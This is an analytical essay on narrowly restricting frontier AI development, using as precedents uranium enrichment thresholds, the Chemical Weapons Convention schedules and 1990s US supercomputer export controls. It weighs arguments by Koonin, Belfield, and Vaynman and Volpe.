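# Restricting only the most dangerous frontier of AI

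## The argument for a narrow restriction, and the objection to it

A narrow restriction on artificial intelligence limits only the most capable or most dangerous part of the technology. Supporters propose it as an alternative to a ban or a general slowdown. They point to industries in which governments have long controlled a few items, such as enriched uranium or certain toxic chemicals, while a large civilian trade continued. Opponents answer that AI is harder to divide this way because companies and armed forces most want the most advanced part. They argue that restricting that part would sacrifice nearly as much as a ban and meet the same resistance. The dispute now has practical stakes because Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

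A developer produces an AI model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until its outputs are useful. Inference is running the trained model to get answers or actions from it. The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, each called a FLOP. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released in 2023, which is ten thousand times as many. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far, so it becomes an ordinary model within a year or two as the frontier moves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot recall it.

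A dual-use technology has civilian uses as well as military or otherwise dangerous ones. An export control requires a licence to send listed items to certain buyers or countries, or bans sending them at all. Lawmakers who want to single out part of AI can use a compute threshold, which covers models trained with more than a set number of FLOP, or a capability threshold, which covers models that tests show can do a particular thing.

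### What earlier restraint gave up

People who think governments could restrain AI usually start with historical examples. *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects cases in which states or inventors delayed or dropped a promising technology. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons. Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb was never built. States undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. Maas thinks people underestimate how often this happens, because weapons that exist are easier to remember and because observers tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

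Critics reply that going without the ten-gigaton bomb affected hardly anyone outside the weapons laboratories, whereas AI is becoming part of ordinary work. Maas concedes much of this. States found it easier to restrain themselves unilaterally when a technology's development was long and uncertain and yielded no profitable products along the way, when a single institution controlled the effort, or when the public disliked the technology. He finds these features absent or weaker in AI.

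The criticism is weaker for three long pauses that Jeffrey Heninger studied for the research group AI Impacts. His colleague Korzekwa (2023) summarised the results in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*. Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has blocked even research into it. American safety oversight raised the cost of building a nuclear power plant tenfold. Trials that deliberately infect volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but regulators and ethics boards did not use them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that loss at $1–10 trillion. These estimates are rough, but even if they are ten times too high, the benefits given up were more than marginal.

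These benefits, however, would have been hard for anyone to profit from. Much of the gain from nuclear power would have been better public health, which utilities can't charge for, and it is unclear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more from an earlier vaccine. Korzekwa calls this uncertainty about who stood to gain the biggest reason to doubt the cases, and he expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. The critics therefore have a better argument than the one about marginal goods. Societies have given up enormous benefits that were spread across many people, but there is much less precedent for giving up benefits that large companies are already collecting.

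### Restricting a small part

A narrow restriction would avoid this difficulty if the restricted part were small enough. Belfield argues that rules for training runs above a compute threshold would affect "only a few companies", and those "only once or twice a year", because a frontier run takes months and occupies a large share of a company's computers. The supply of hardware is also concentrated. Many steps in the production of AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each dual-use item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59. Belfield would prefer to regulate capabilities directly, but developers know how much compute a model will use before they train it, and often learn what it can do only after training or even after release.

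He also says that the argument assumes greater capability will keep requiring more compute. The argument weakens if better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, or if developers learn to spread one training run over many distant sites.

Another difficulty is that Belfield's figures count how many companies and training runs a rule would affect. That is a fair measure of the burden when a rule requires developers to notify the government, assess risks and submit to tests, which is most of what he proposes at first. It is a poor measure when a rule forbids the run, because such a rule can remove a lot of value even if it affects only a handful of companies once or twice a year. Every hospital, software firm and ministry that would have used the resulting model would go without it.

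Supporters answer by distinguishing training from inference. *The Closing Window* (2026) sketches a regime that prohibits training above a compute limit but permits inference on existing systems. Existing products would keep working, and users would miss out only on better ones. But the same sketch gives reason to doubt that the restriction would stay narrow. It also restricts research that raises general capabilities or makes distributed training easier. If catastrophically dangerous models came to exist, inspectors would have to monitor inference too, including on small clusters, to catch weapons work or recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors).

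The campaign group ControlAI faces a similar problem. Leahy and Alfour set out the group's position in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*. They want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that could outcompete humanity, everywhere in the world, but they oppose a ban on new data centres in the United States alone. They concede that what they call the precursors of superintelligence, which include computing power and today's models, matter greatly to armies and economies. Yet their treaty would regulate and monitor these precursors, and they suggest sanctions on countries that "automate too much of their economy". Although the treaty would prohibit only superintelligence, enforcing it as they describe would reach far into ordinary commerce.

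### Koonin's three problems

The fullest recent statement of the opposing view is *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper by the physicist Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy. Koonin (2026) accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI in lending, hiring or medicine, and notes that they already do. He objects to regulating development, the training of ever more capable systems, and sees three obstacles to it.

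One difficulty is verification. Making a nuclear weapon takes enrichment plants, reactors and special materials, which inspectors can visit and satellites can see. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that synthesise DNA can still screen orders for dangerous sequences. Koonin argues that AI offers no comparable way to check. The chips are on sale, the methods are in the open literature, and for a determined actor "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". From outside, training a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster looks like running a weather forecast.

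That is true of the model in his example, which is far below the frontier, but much less true of the runs Belfield has in mind. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on the lessons of arms control, Daley (2026) describes a large training cluster as an industrial installation that needs power, cooling and networking and depends on a concentrated chip supply. Outsiders can find it, but they cannot easily tell what it is computing without access to its records, so Koonin's point still holds in a weaker form. It would hold in full if algorithmic progress brought dangerous capabilities within reach of small clusters.

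The next obstacle Koonin raises is national self-interest. States sign agreements and defect once the sacrifices become visible; he cites the climate accords of Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris. The temptation is stronger with AI, because a lead brings advantages in intelligence, cyber operations and logistics as well as money. Democracies would comply openly while closed states could treat compliance as optional, so the agreement would bind the competitors of the governments that cause most concern. Historically, he writes, nations "comply when compliance is cheap and defect when it is not". A supporter of narrow restriction can accept this, since the restriction is kept narrow so that complying requires little sacrifice. Whether it would require little depends on how much military advantage comes from the frontier itself.

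The last obstacle is the breadth of AI's benefits. Nuclear weapons are mainly for mass destruction, so few voters feel a loss when they are restricted. Koonin says restraint in AI means forgoing better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields, and that oncologists, farmers and teachers will object. He thinks no administration could resist them for long. He also thinks popular hostility to AI in the United States would not help it do so, because that hostility concerns energy use, hiring and policing and has little to do with whether the country stays at the frontier.

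This is the weakest of the three arguments against a narrow limit, though it may be the strongest against a broad one. Koonin lists the benefits of AI as a whole and does not separate those that need the next frontier model from those that existing or specialised systems already supply. He also compares AI with nuclear weapons but leaves out nuclear power, a widely beneficial civilian technology that several democracies have held back for decades.

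Koonin would also support some narrow rules, including international agreements on lethal weapons without meaningful human control, on AI-assisted design of biological or chemical weapons, and on AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command systems. He would model these on the Chemical Weapons Convention and the screening of DNA orders. He argues that in those areas the harmful use is distinct enough from the beneficial ones for a prohibition to be meaningful. Koonin and Belfield therefore both want a narrow restriction, but Koonin would define it by application and Belfield by the scale of training. Restricting by application suits a system built for one harmful purpose, but it suits a general-purpose model poorly, because the knowledge that helps a chemist design a medicine can also help design a poison.

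### Distinguishability and integration

Political scientists have tried to say more exactly which dual-use technologies states manage to limit. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe note that nearly every technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone explains little, and they replace it with two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It depends on physical appearance, how much military and civilian development overlap, how owners deploy the technology, and how quickly one use can be converted into the other. When distinguishability is low, states need intrusive inspections to catch cheating. Integration is how widely and deeply armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspections endanger the inspected state, because inspectors who come to check one item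 also see much else. Each property can be high or low, which gives four combinations. Vaynman and Volpe compared these with the history of 24 weapons technologies, divided into 29 episodes.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Low integration | Long-range rockets after 1970: agreements with a mix of checks | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| High integration | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on each side's own intelligence or on limited inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970: no agreements |

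The bottom right cell, called the "dead zone", holds five episodes. States reached an agreement in only one of them, biological technology since 1953, and that agreement has no verification protocol. In the paper's own coding, the theory gets strong support in 23 of the 29 episodes, moderate support in one, and neither support nor contradiction in five. That is a good record, but the same people judged both the properties and the outcomes, and they set aside other influences such as the balance of power.

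Technologies can also move from one cell to another. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, in part because Soviet space launchers and missiles shared boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos and the space launchers had grown larger and visibly different. American negotiators dropped the demand for inspections, and agreements followed. Space technology, by contrast, became harder to restrict. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s so much military and commercial activity depended on satellites that the United States would not accept the inspections that a ban on anti-satellite weapons required.

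AI was not one of the 24 technologies Vaynman and Volpe studied. They place it in the dead zone by extrapolation, because military and civilian systems look alike and states will not expose their algorithms. They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess, and admit that this allows a response only after the damage is done. The forecast is plausible but less secure than their historical findings, since their sample excludes technologies that only enable other weapons, such as electricity, and AI resembles these in many of its uses. They also treat AI as a single technology, whereas a narrow restriction depends on separating the most dangerous systems from the rest. Daley places frontier computing somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. In his view, it is visible like a silo but is also used for permitted research, commercial products and intelligence work,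 just as a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. He thinks monitoring training compute is defensible for now, but that training compute is a poor permanent proxy because models can gain new abilities from more computation at inference.

In this theory, "integration" measures the secrets that inspection would expose, not the value that a country would lose by giving the technology up. Inspections to enforce a limit could expose few secrets even if the country lost a lot by accepting it, or many secrets even if it lost little.

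### Denying others and binding oneself

Many of the precedents for narrow restriction are export controls, which let a state keep what it denies to others. Its companies lose some sales, but its own army, laboratories and consumers can go on using the item. A limit on frontier training denies the next model even to the country that would have built it, so Koonin's self-interest problem is most serious for limits of this kind. Leahy and Alfour think a country does well to ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because nobody could control such a system. But they consider its precursors useful in themselves, and they call an American ban on new data centres, adopted alone, "unilateral disarmament". They propose a treaty whose provisions take effect only after a critical mass of countries has joined.

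Denial also has problems, because rivals have strong reason to smuggle the denied item or learn to make it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws on the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals cannot be expected to consider a proposal fair if it locks in one nation's lead. Belfield proposes combining denial with self-restraint. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, only countries with certified rules for frontier training could import advanced chips, so access to the chips would reward countries for accepting the limit.

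An export control that held for decades thus shows that a government could draw a line and enforce it against foreigners. It is weak evidence that the same government would have stopped at the line itself. Four questions help to establish how much any given limit can teach about AI:

- How did the rule define the restricted part? A physical quantity is easier to check than a purpose, but it may follow the danger less closely.
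- How much value lay in that part, and could particular companies or armed forces capture it?
- Did the limit survive technical progress? For AI this includes algorithmic progress and distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can bring a follower close to the frontier without a frontier-sized run.
- Who bore the cost: the state that made the rule, its companies, or the foreigners whom it shut out?

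## Uranium enrichment and toxic chemicals: limits inside civilian industries

Nuclear power and the chemical industry are the best precedents for a narrow restriction. Plants in both industries could supply weapons programs as well as ordinary customers, and most governments have accepted limits that left both industries running. Neither set of limits is simply a ban on everything above a technical threshold.

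### Low and highly enriched uranium

Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the fast chain reaction of a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, today mostly by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent. *The Devil's Work*, a physics article on the effort enrichment takes, notes that many research and medical-isotope reactors use fuel close to 20 percent, that some naval reactors use far more, and that weapons-grade uranium begins at about 90 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and American law (22 U.S.C. § 6324) both set the border between low and highly enriched uranium at 20 percent.

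Enriching uranium above 20 percent does not in itself break the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and open their civilian nuclear material to inspection. In return, they keep the right to nuclear energy, while the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons and promise to negotiate disarmament. Vaynman and Volpe recount that the chief American negotiator admitted it was "not possible" to define the forbidden activities more fully. The treaty therefore left the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment, open to any state that let inspectors check it. Inspectors use the 20 percent threshold mainly to decide how closely to look. PBS reported that they should normally verify highly enriched material every month.

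The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives inspectors three tasks in most countries: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activity anywhere else. The first is largely bookkeeping. A state reports how much uranium it holds, where, in what chemical form and at what enrichment, and inspectors compare the records with the material. For enrichment plants, a 1965 American study proposed measuring the electricity and uranium going in and the product and waste coming out. Koonin's contrast between nuclear material and software relies on uranium being physical, so that whatever leaves one account has to appear in another. Hidden sites are much harder to detect, as Iraq's secret weapons programme showed in the early 1990s. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in the states that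 accept it.

### How much of the work comes before the line

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). They assign uranium in which a fraction x is uranium-235 the value

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The work a plant does is the value of its product and waste minus the value of its feed, each multiplied by its mass:

SWU = P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed)

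Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent uranium-235, starting from natural uranium at 0.711 percent and leaving 0.3 percent in the waste. All the uranium-235 in the feed ends up in either the product or the waste, so the plant needs (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.2 kg of feed and leaves 217.2 kg of waste. The values are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. The work is 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869, or about 193 SWU.

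The operator can also pause at a lower enrichment and continue later. If the waste stays at 0.3 percent in every step, the steps add up to the same 193 SWU, so one can calculate each step's share of the work.

| Share of uranium-235 | Material needed for 1 kg at 90 percent | Work already done | Share of total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711 percent (natural) | 218.2 kg | 0 SWU | 0 percent |
| 5 percent | 19.1 kg | 137 SWU | 71 percent |
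| 20 percent | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90 percent |
| 60 percent | 1.5 kg | 188 SWU | 98 percent |
| 90 percent | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100 percent |

Most of the effort in enriching uranium goes into removing uranium-238, most of which is removed early. Natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. At 5 percent enrichment there are 19, and at 20 percent only four. Citizendium's *Separative Work Units (SWUs)* puts the enrichment cost of 5 kg of bomb-grade uranium at $115,000 from natural feed and $10,000 from 20 percent feed, which means 91 percent of the work is done by the time uranium reaches 20 percent. The exact share depends slightly on the assumed waste. SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* says enrichment plants cause such concern because so little work remains after that point.

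The scale of civilian enrichment makes the problem worse, because the enrichment that fuels one large power station for a year could instead produce enough uranium for more than twenty weapons. By Citizendium's figures, a plant with a capacity of a million SWU a year can fuel about eight such stations, so each uses roughly 125,000 SWU. That much enrichment could produce some 650 kg of weapons-grade uranium, and the IAEA's planning figure for a single weapon is 25 kg of uranium-235.

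A state can therefore complete most of the work needed for a bomb without breaking the treaty. The limit can still work because inspectors can monitor the permitted material, but it depends on their continued access and on how quickly other states respond.

### Iran's stock

Under a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran also agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride. Enriching uranium to 3.67 percent takes about 64 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so the stockpile limit mattered as much as the enrichment limit. A stock of that size contains only about 7 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of the IAEA's figure for one weapon. A cap on the size of single AI training runs would resemble the enrichment limit without the stockpile limit.

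The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded both limits. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 6,024.4 kg of uranium enriched up to 5 percent, 184.1 kg up to 20 percent and 440.9 kg up to 60 percent. About 98 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade had already been done on the 60 percent stock. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that stock could supply as many as ten bombs. The stock enriched up to 5 percent, the usual level for reactor fuel, could contain slightly more uranium-235 in total, but it would take about twelve times as much work as the 60 percent stock to produce each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium.

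The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment, so none of this exceeded one. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025, but the finding concerned Iran's failure to cooperate on undeclared material and sites. In a later statement to the board, the EU objected to the 60 percent stock itself, saying that it had "no credible civilian justification" and that no other non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty had produced so much. The older UN resolutions ordering Iran to suspend enrichment came back into force only on 28 September 2025, according to *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* in Arms Control Today.

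Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran has not let them return to the bombed sites. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

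Negotiations have since centered on the same material. In June 2026, American officials read out a draft memorandum that required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Days earlier, Iran's state news agency had said Tehran would insist on enriching uranium and keeping its existing material, according to AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*. In November, Iran's security chief was still refusing to send the uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

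That month the IAEA told its members that it did not know where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency also still could not account for the highly enriched stock. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter.

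In Iran's case, a narrow limit worked better for detecting trouble than for stopping it. Before the war, inspectors had physically verified all but 8 kg of the 60 percent stock. Foreign governments could also see that it was not fuel for power stations, because civilian demand ends so far below that level. But the treaty let Iran complete all but a few percent of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade material, and the other states then had to choose between bargaining and force. They lost the inspections by using force. A compute threshold would share this weakness if a little more training could make a permitted model dangerous. It would be harder to judge how close a permitted model was to that point, because nobody has an equivalent of the separative-work formula for AI capabilities.

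### What nuclear states and firms gave up

Highly enriched uranium was close to worthless to the electricity industry. Firms mainly worried that the treaty would let inspectors see too much. West German officials feared in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would spy on their nuclear technology, and President Johnson tried to ease such fears by offering to open America's peaceful nuclear facilities to the IAEA. Vaynman and Volpe think states accepted the inspections because nuclear technology is largely separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces.

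Exporting countries were less willing to agree to restrictions on a wider part of the same industry. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from an ostensibly civilian reactor. American diplomats then asked the main exporting countries to restrict enrichment, reprocessing (the extraction of plutonium from used fuel) and heavy-water supply. Other exporters refused formal limits covering all three, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines called only for "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. These technologies were commercially useful, and some countries also wanted them so that they would not depend on foreign fuel. The industry and the danger were the same in both cases, so the contrast is good evidence that narrower restrictions meet less resistance.

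### Three schedules and a rule about purpose

The chemical industry resembles AI more closely than nuclear power does, because nearly every other industry buys from it. Vaynman and Volpe put its annual output at $3–4 trillion and cite an estimate of well over 70,000 products. Many chemical plants can switch between products, and outside observers cannot tell what they are making. For example, the nerve agent sarin and ethylene glycol, a common industrial compound, are both clear, colourless liquids.

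The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, or schedules. Governments declare which plants handle these chemicals, and in what amounts, to the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

| | Examples | Commercial use | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, sulfur mustard, ricin | Very little | A state may hold at most one tonne in all, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
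| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and of mustard gas | Moderate | Plants declare yearly amounts above 1 kg, 100 kg or one tonne, depending on the chemical; inspections start at ten times those amounts |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Large | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year; inspections start above 200 tonnes |

The controls are looser for chemicals with more commercial use, even though some of those on the third list are deadly. Armies used phosgene as a weapon in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. If the treaty had controlled phosgene as tightly as sarin, it would have closed ordinary factories.

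The convention's second article defines any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and amounts that fit that purpose. This definition, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, covers chemicals that are not on the schedules, including ones that have not been invented yet. Vaynman and Volpe give chlorine as an example of a Schedule 3 chemical, but it is on none of the three schedules because water treatment and industry use too much of it. A government that drops chlorine on a town still violates the convention.

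A rule based on purpose is hard to enforce on its own. After the First World War, the Allies told inspectors in Germany to separate general-use machinery from machinery meant for arms, but the inspectors often could not because the same machines served both purposes. The convention's drafters supplemented the purpose rule with lists of chemicals that determine where inspectors go. The 20 percent line for uranium enrichment has a similar role. In both regimes, crossing a technical threshold mostly triggers scrutiny, while the prohibition itself applies to weapons. Only Schedule 1, with its one-tonne ceiling, comes close to capping the material itself. These regimes offer solid precedents for an AI law requiring developers to test and report models above a compute threshold, but far fewer for a law forbidding such models.

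### Why chemical companies agreed

Governments began to negotiate a full ban on chemical weapons in 1980, and the Soviet Union accepted mandatory on-site inspections in 1987. The talks then turned to civilian industry, where thousands of plants would need checking and companies feared for their trade secrets. Companies helped the negotiators write procedures to protect those secrets. The final text allows inspectors into a site but lets the host "manage access", for instance by locking away data or covering sensitive equipment.

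Chemical companies also had less to lose than most industries would, because governments already inspected and regulated them for safety and pollution. One industry leader told a conference in the 1980s that many countries required extensive reporting on a plant's operations. The treaty added declarations, staff time and visits from foreign inspectors. It normally limits routine inspections to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and 24 hours at a Schedule 3 plant. Most firms faced administrative costs but did not have to withdraw a profitable product.

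Staying outside the convention would have been expensive, because it bars members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members and requires assurances about the final use of Schedule 3 chemicals exported to them. Before the US Senate voted on ratification in 1997, the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, warned that refusing to ratify would put up to $600 million a year in exports at risk. Once large markets were joining, companies with foreign customers had a commercial reason to want their own governments to join. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would create a similar incentive.

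Governments have committed the most serious known violations of the treaty. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. International investigators later blamed its forces for further attacks with sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. Britain holds Russia responsible for poisoning Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury in 2018, which Russia denies. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that were not on any schedule until members added them to Schedule 1 in 2019. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a Schedule 3 chemical, against Ukrainian troops, which Russia also denied. Routine checks on commercial plants would probably have detected none of these violations. The treaty has still achieved a great deal, since states had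 destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023.

### How far smallness explains the consent

The three schedules have fewer than fifty entries, although some cover whole families of compounds. The chemicals under the tightest controls had almost no market, and those with large markets faced only declarations and inspections. This largely explains why companies cooperated, though the trade penalties and the companies' familiarity with regulation also contributed.

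It explains less well why armies cooperated. Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) argues that whether states want to limit a weapon depends most on its military value, and that most successful bans concern weapons that are not especially effective. States weigh that value against how horrible or destabilising they think the weapon is. Gas fits this account well because it was horrible and armies had confined it to specialist units with a narrow range of tasks. Vaynman and Volpe count the chemical ban as strong support for their own theory on similar grounds. They rate the chemical industry as highly integrated into the civilian economy, and the case fits their theory only because the weapons were separate from the rest of the armed forces.

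Nuclear weapons had far greater military value than chemical weapons, and states were less willing to give them up. The five recognised powers kept theirs, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb. Many other states renounced nuclear weapons, some under the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. The restricted part of the civilian industry was about as small for nuclear technology as for chemicals, so states' greater reluctance to give up nuclear weapons must come largely from the weapons' value to governments.

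## Supercomputer exports: a performance limit overtaken by ordinary computers

A computer that counts as exceptionally fast becomes ordinary within a decade, whereas uranium enriched to 20 percent is as close to weapons grade today as it was fifty years ago. From the mid-1980s the United States tried to keep its fastest computers out of foreign weapons programmes while its companies sold slower ones almost everywhere. Officials defined the restricted computers by speed, so they had to keep raising the limit.

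### The measure and the four tiers

Supercomputer exports were easy to control at first. The machines were large and few, and they needed long-term support from their makers, so a secret buyer would have struggled to run one. Cray Research introduced the first supercomputers in the mid-1970s, and in 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main producers, agreed to coordinate their exports. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, judges that this system worked until the mid to late 1980s, when cheaper machines began to reach the same speeds.

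Regulators came to measure speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. A real program's speed also depends on memory and the connections between processors. MTOPS is a rate, whereas the compute thresholds proposed for AI count the total operations in a training run. Someone can often get around a limit on speed by running the same calculation for longer on a slower computer, but this does not get around a limit on total operations.

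In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers, according to how much their purchases worried it.

| Tier | Countries | Computers that needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | None |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, South Africa and most of Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers, above 7,000 for everyone else |
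| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan and Syria | Almost all, and officials normally refused |

A personal computer with a Pentium II processor, a common model in 1998, was rated at about 408 MTOPS, so the limit for civilian buyers in Russia and China was about 17 times that. An American company could sell a 5,000-MTOPS machine to a Chinese bank without a licence, but not to a Chinese missile institute. The company itself had to decide which kind of customer it had.

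### A rule with two bounds

The new limits relied heavily on a Stanford University study of November 1995 by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, which the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. Its reasoning gives a rule for any limit on performance. The limit should lie above the speed that governments can no longer control, because a lower one hinders honest sellers without stopping determined buyers. It should also lie below the speed that important military work requires, because a higher one lets that work go ahead. If U is the highest uncontrollable speed and M is the lowest speed that the military work needs, a limit L makes sense only when

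U < L < M

Goodman and his colleagues put U at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and expected it to reach 7,000 by 1997. They found that many American national-security programs ran at about 7,000 MTOPS, and many others at 10,000 or more. In 1995, therefore, a limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would have met both conditions for all these programs. By 1997, a limit could have protected only the more demanding programs, and it would have had to be between 7,000 and 10,000. Chip performance was doubling about every 18 months, and at that pace U would rise from 7,000 to 10,000 in about nine months (18 × log₂(10,000 / 7,000)).

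The administration followed the rule only in part. Its limits of 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS matched the study's figures, but its 2,000-MTOPS limit for military buyers was far below the level the study called uncontrollable. Officials later said they had chosen it to be conservative, but could produce no documents explaining the choice. The limit could not keep computers of that speed from a resourceful weapons laboratory, though it did make it illegal for an American company to supply them without a licence.

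### The dispute over the evidence

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, challenged the estimates for both bounds. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the Stanford authors had no data showing that computers were uncontrollable at the speeds they named. They defined controllability by comparing the difficulty of tracking computers with what government and industry were willing to spend on it, but they never estimated the cost. They also suggested that a model of computer becomes hard to track once 200 to several thousand have been sold, a range too vague to determine where to set a limit.

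The estimate of military need had a bigger gap, because it covered only American uses of fast computers. The two departments had asked the authors to assess what countries of concern could do with such computers, but the government had not systematically collected information about foreign uses. The authors recommended that it do so. The administration raised the limits without doing its own threat analysis.

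The Energy Department finally studied the nuclear risk in June 1998 and concluded that China's weapons programme stood to gain most from faster computers, particularly under a ban on nuclear testing. It also thought that India and Pakistan could now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, because their tests that May had given them data. Those speeds were already below the level that Goodman and his colleagues considered uncontrollable, so M was lower than U for that use and no limit could have satisfied the rule.

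Military computing needs also varied greatly between countries. In *High Performance Computers*, the House Select Committee that investigated technology transfers to China published estimates of the computing power needed for nuclear weapons work. These estimates are shown below in MTOPS.

| | Rudimentary weapons | Intermediate weapons | Advanced or ageing weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| With test data | 200–400 | 200–400 | 400–10,000 |
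| With some test data | 400–1,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 4,000–1,000,000 |
| Without test data | 400–4,000 | 4,000–10,000 | Above 1,000,000 |

Weapons designers who can draw on past tests can manage with slower computers, and fast computers partly make up for a lack of tests. Countries' computing needs therefore differed too much for a single limit to suit all fifty in the third tier.

The committee also counted 192 programs in use across the American defence establishment, of which 107 ran on machines faster than 7,000 MTOPS. This is limited support for a limit at 7,000, because it shows what American researchers used rather than what foreign researchers needed. Researchers generally take the fastest computer they can get, and many programs will run on a slower one with less detail or a longer wait. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) mention in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*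 that American engineers designed the F-22, then the country's most advanced fighter, on a 958-MTOPS Cray.

The two sides met at a September 1998 hearing, whose record was printed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). GAO had found that American subsidiaries dominated foreign sales, and that China, India and Russia could build only small numbers of machines, at about 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, replied that GAO had answered the wrong question. He said China needed perhaps ten computers, not an industry that could compete with IBM, and that thousands of American machines were already in use around the world, with dealers offering used ones over the internet. He said the market had since confirmed the Stanford forecast. He also acknowledged that the administration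 had first asked what it could control and only then considered national security.

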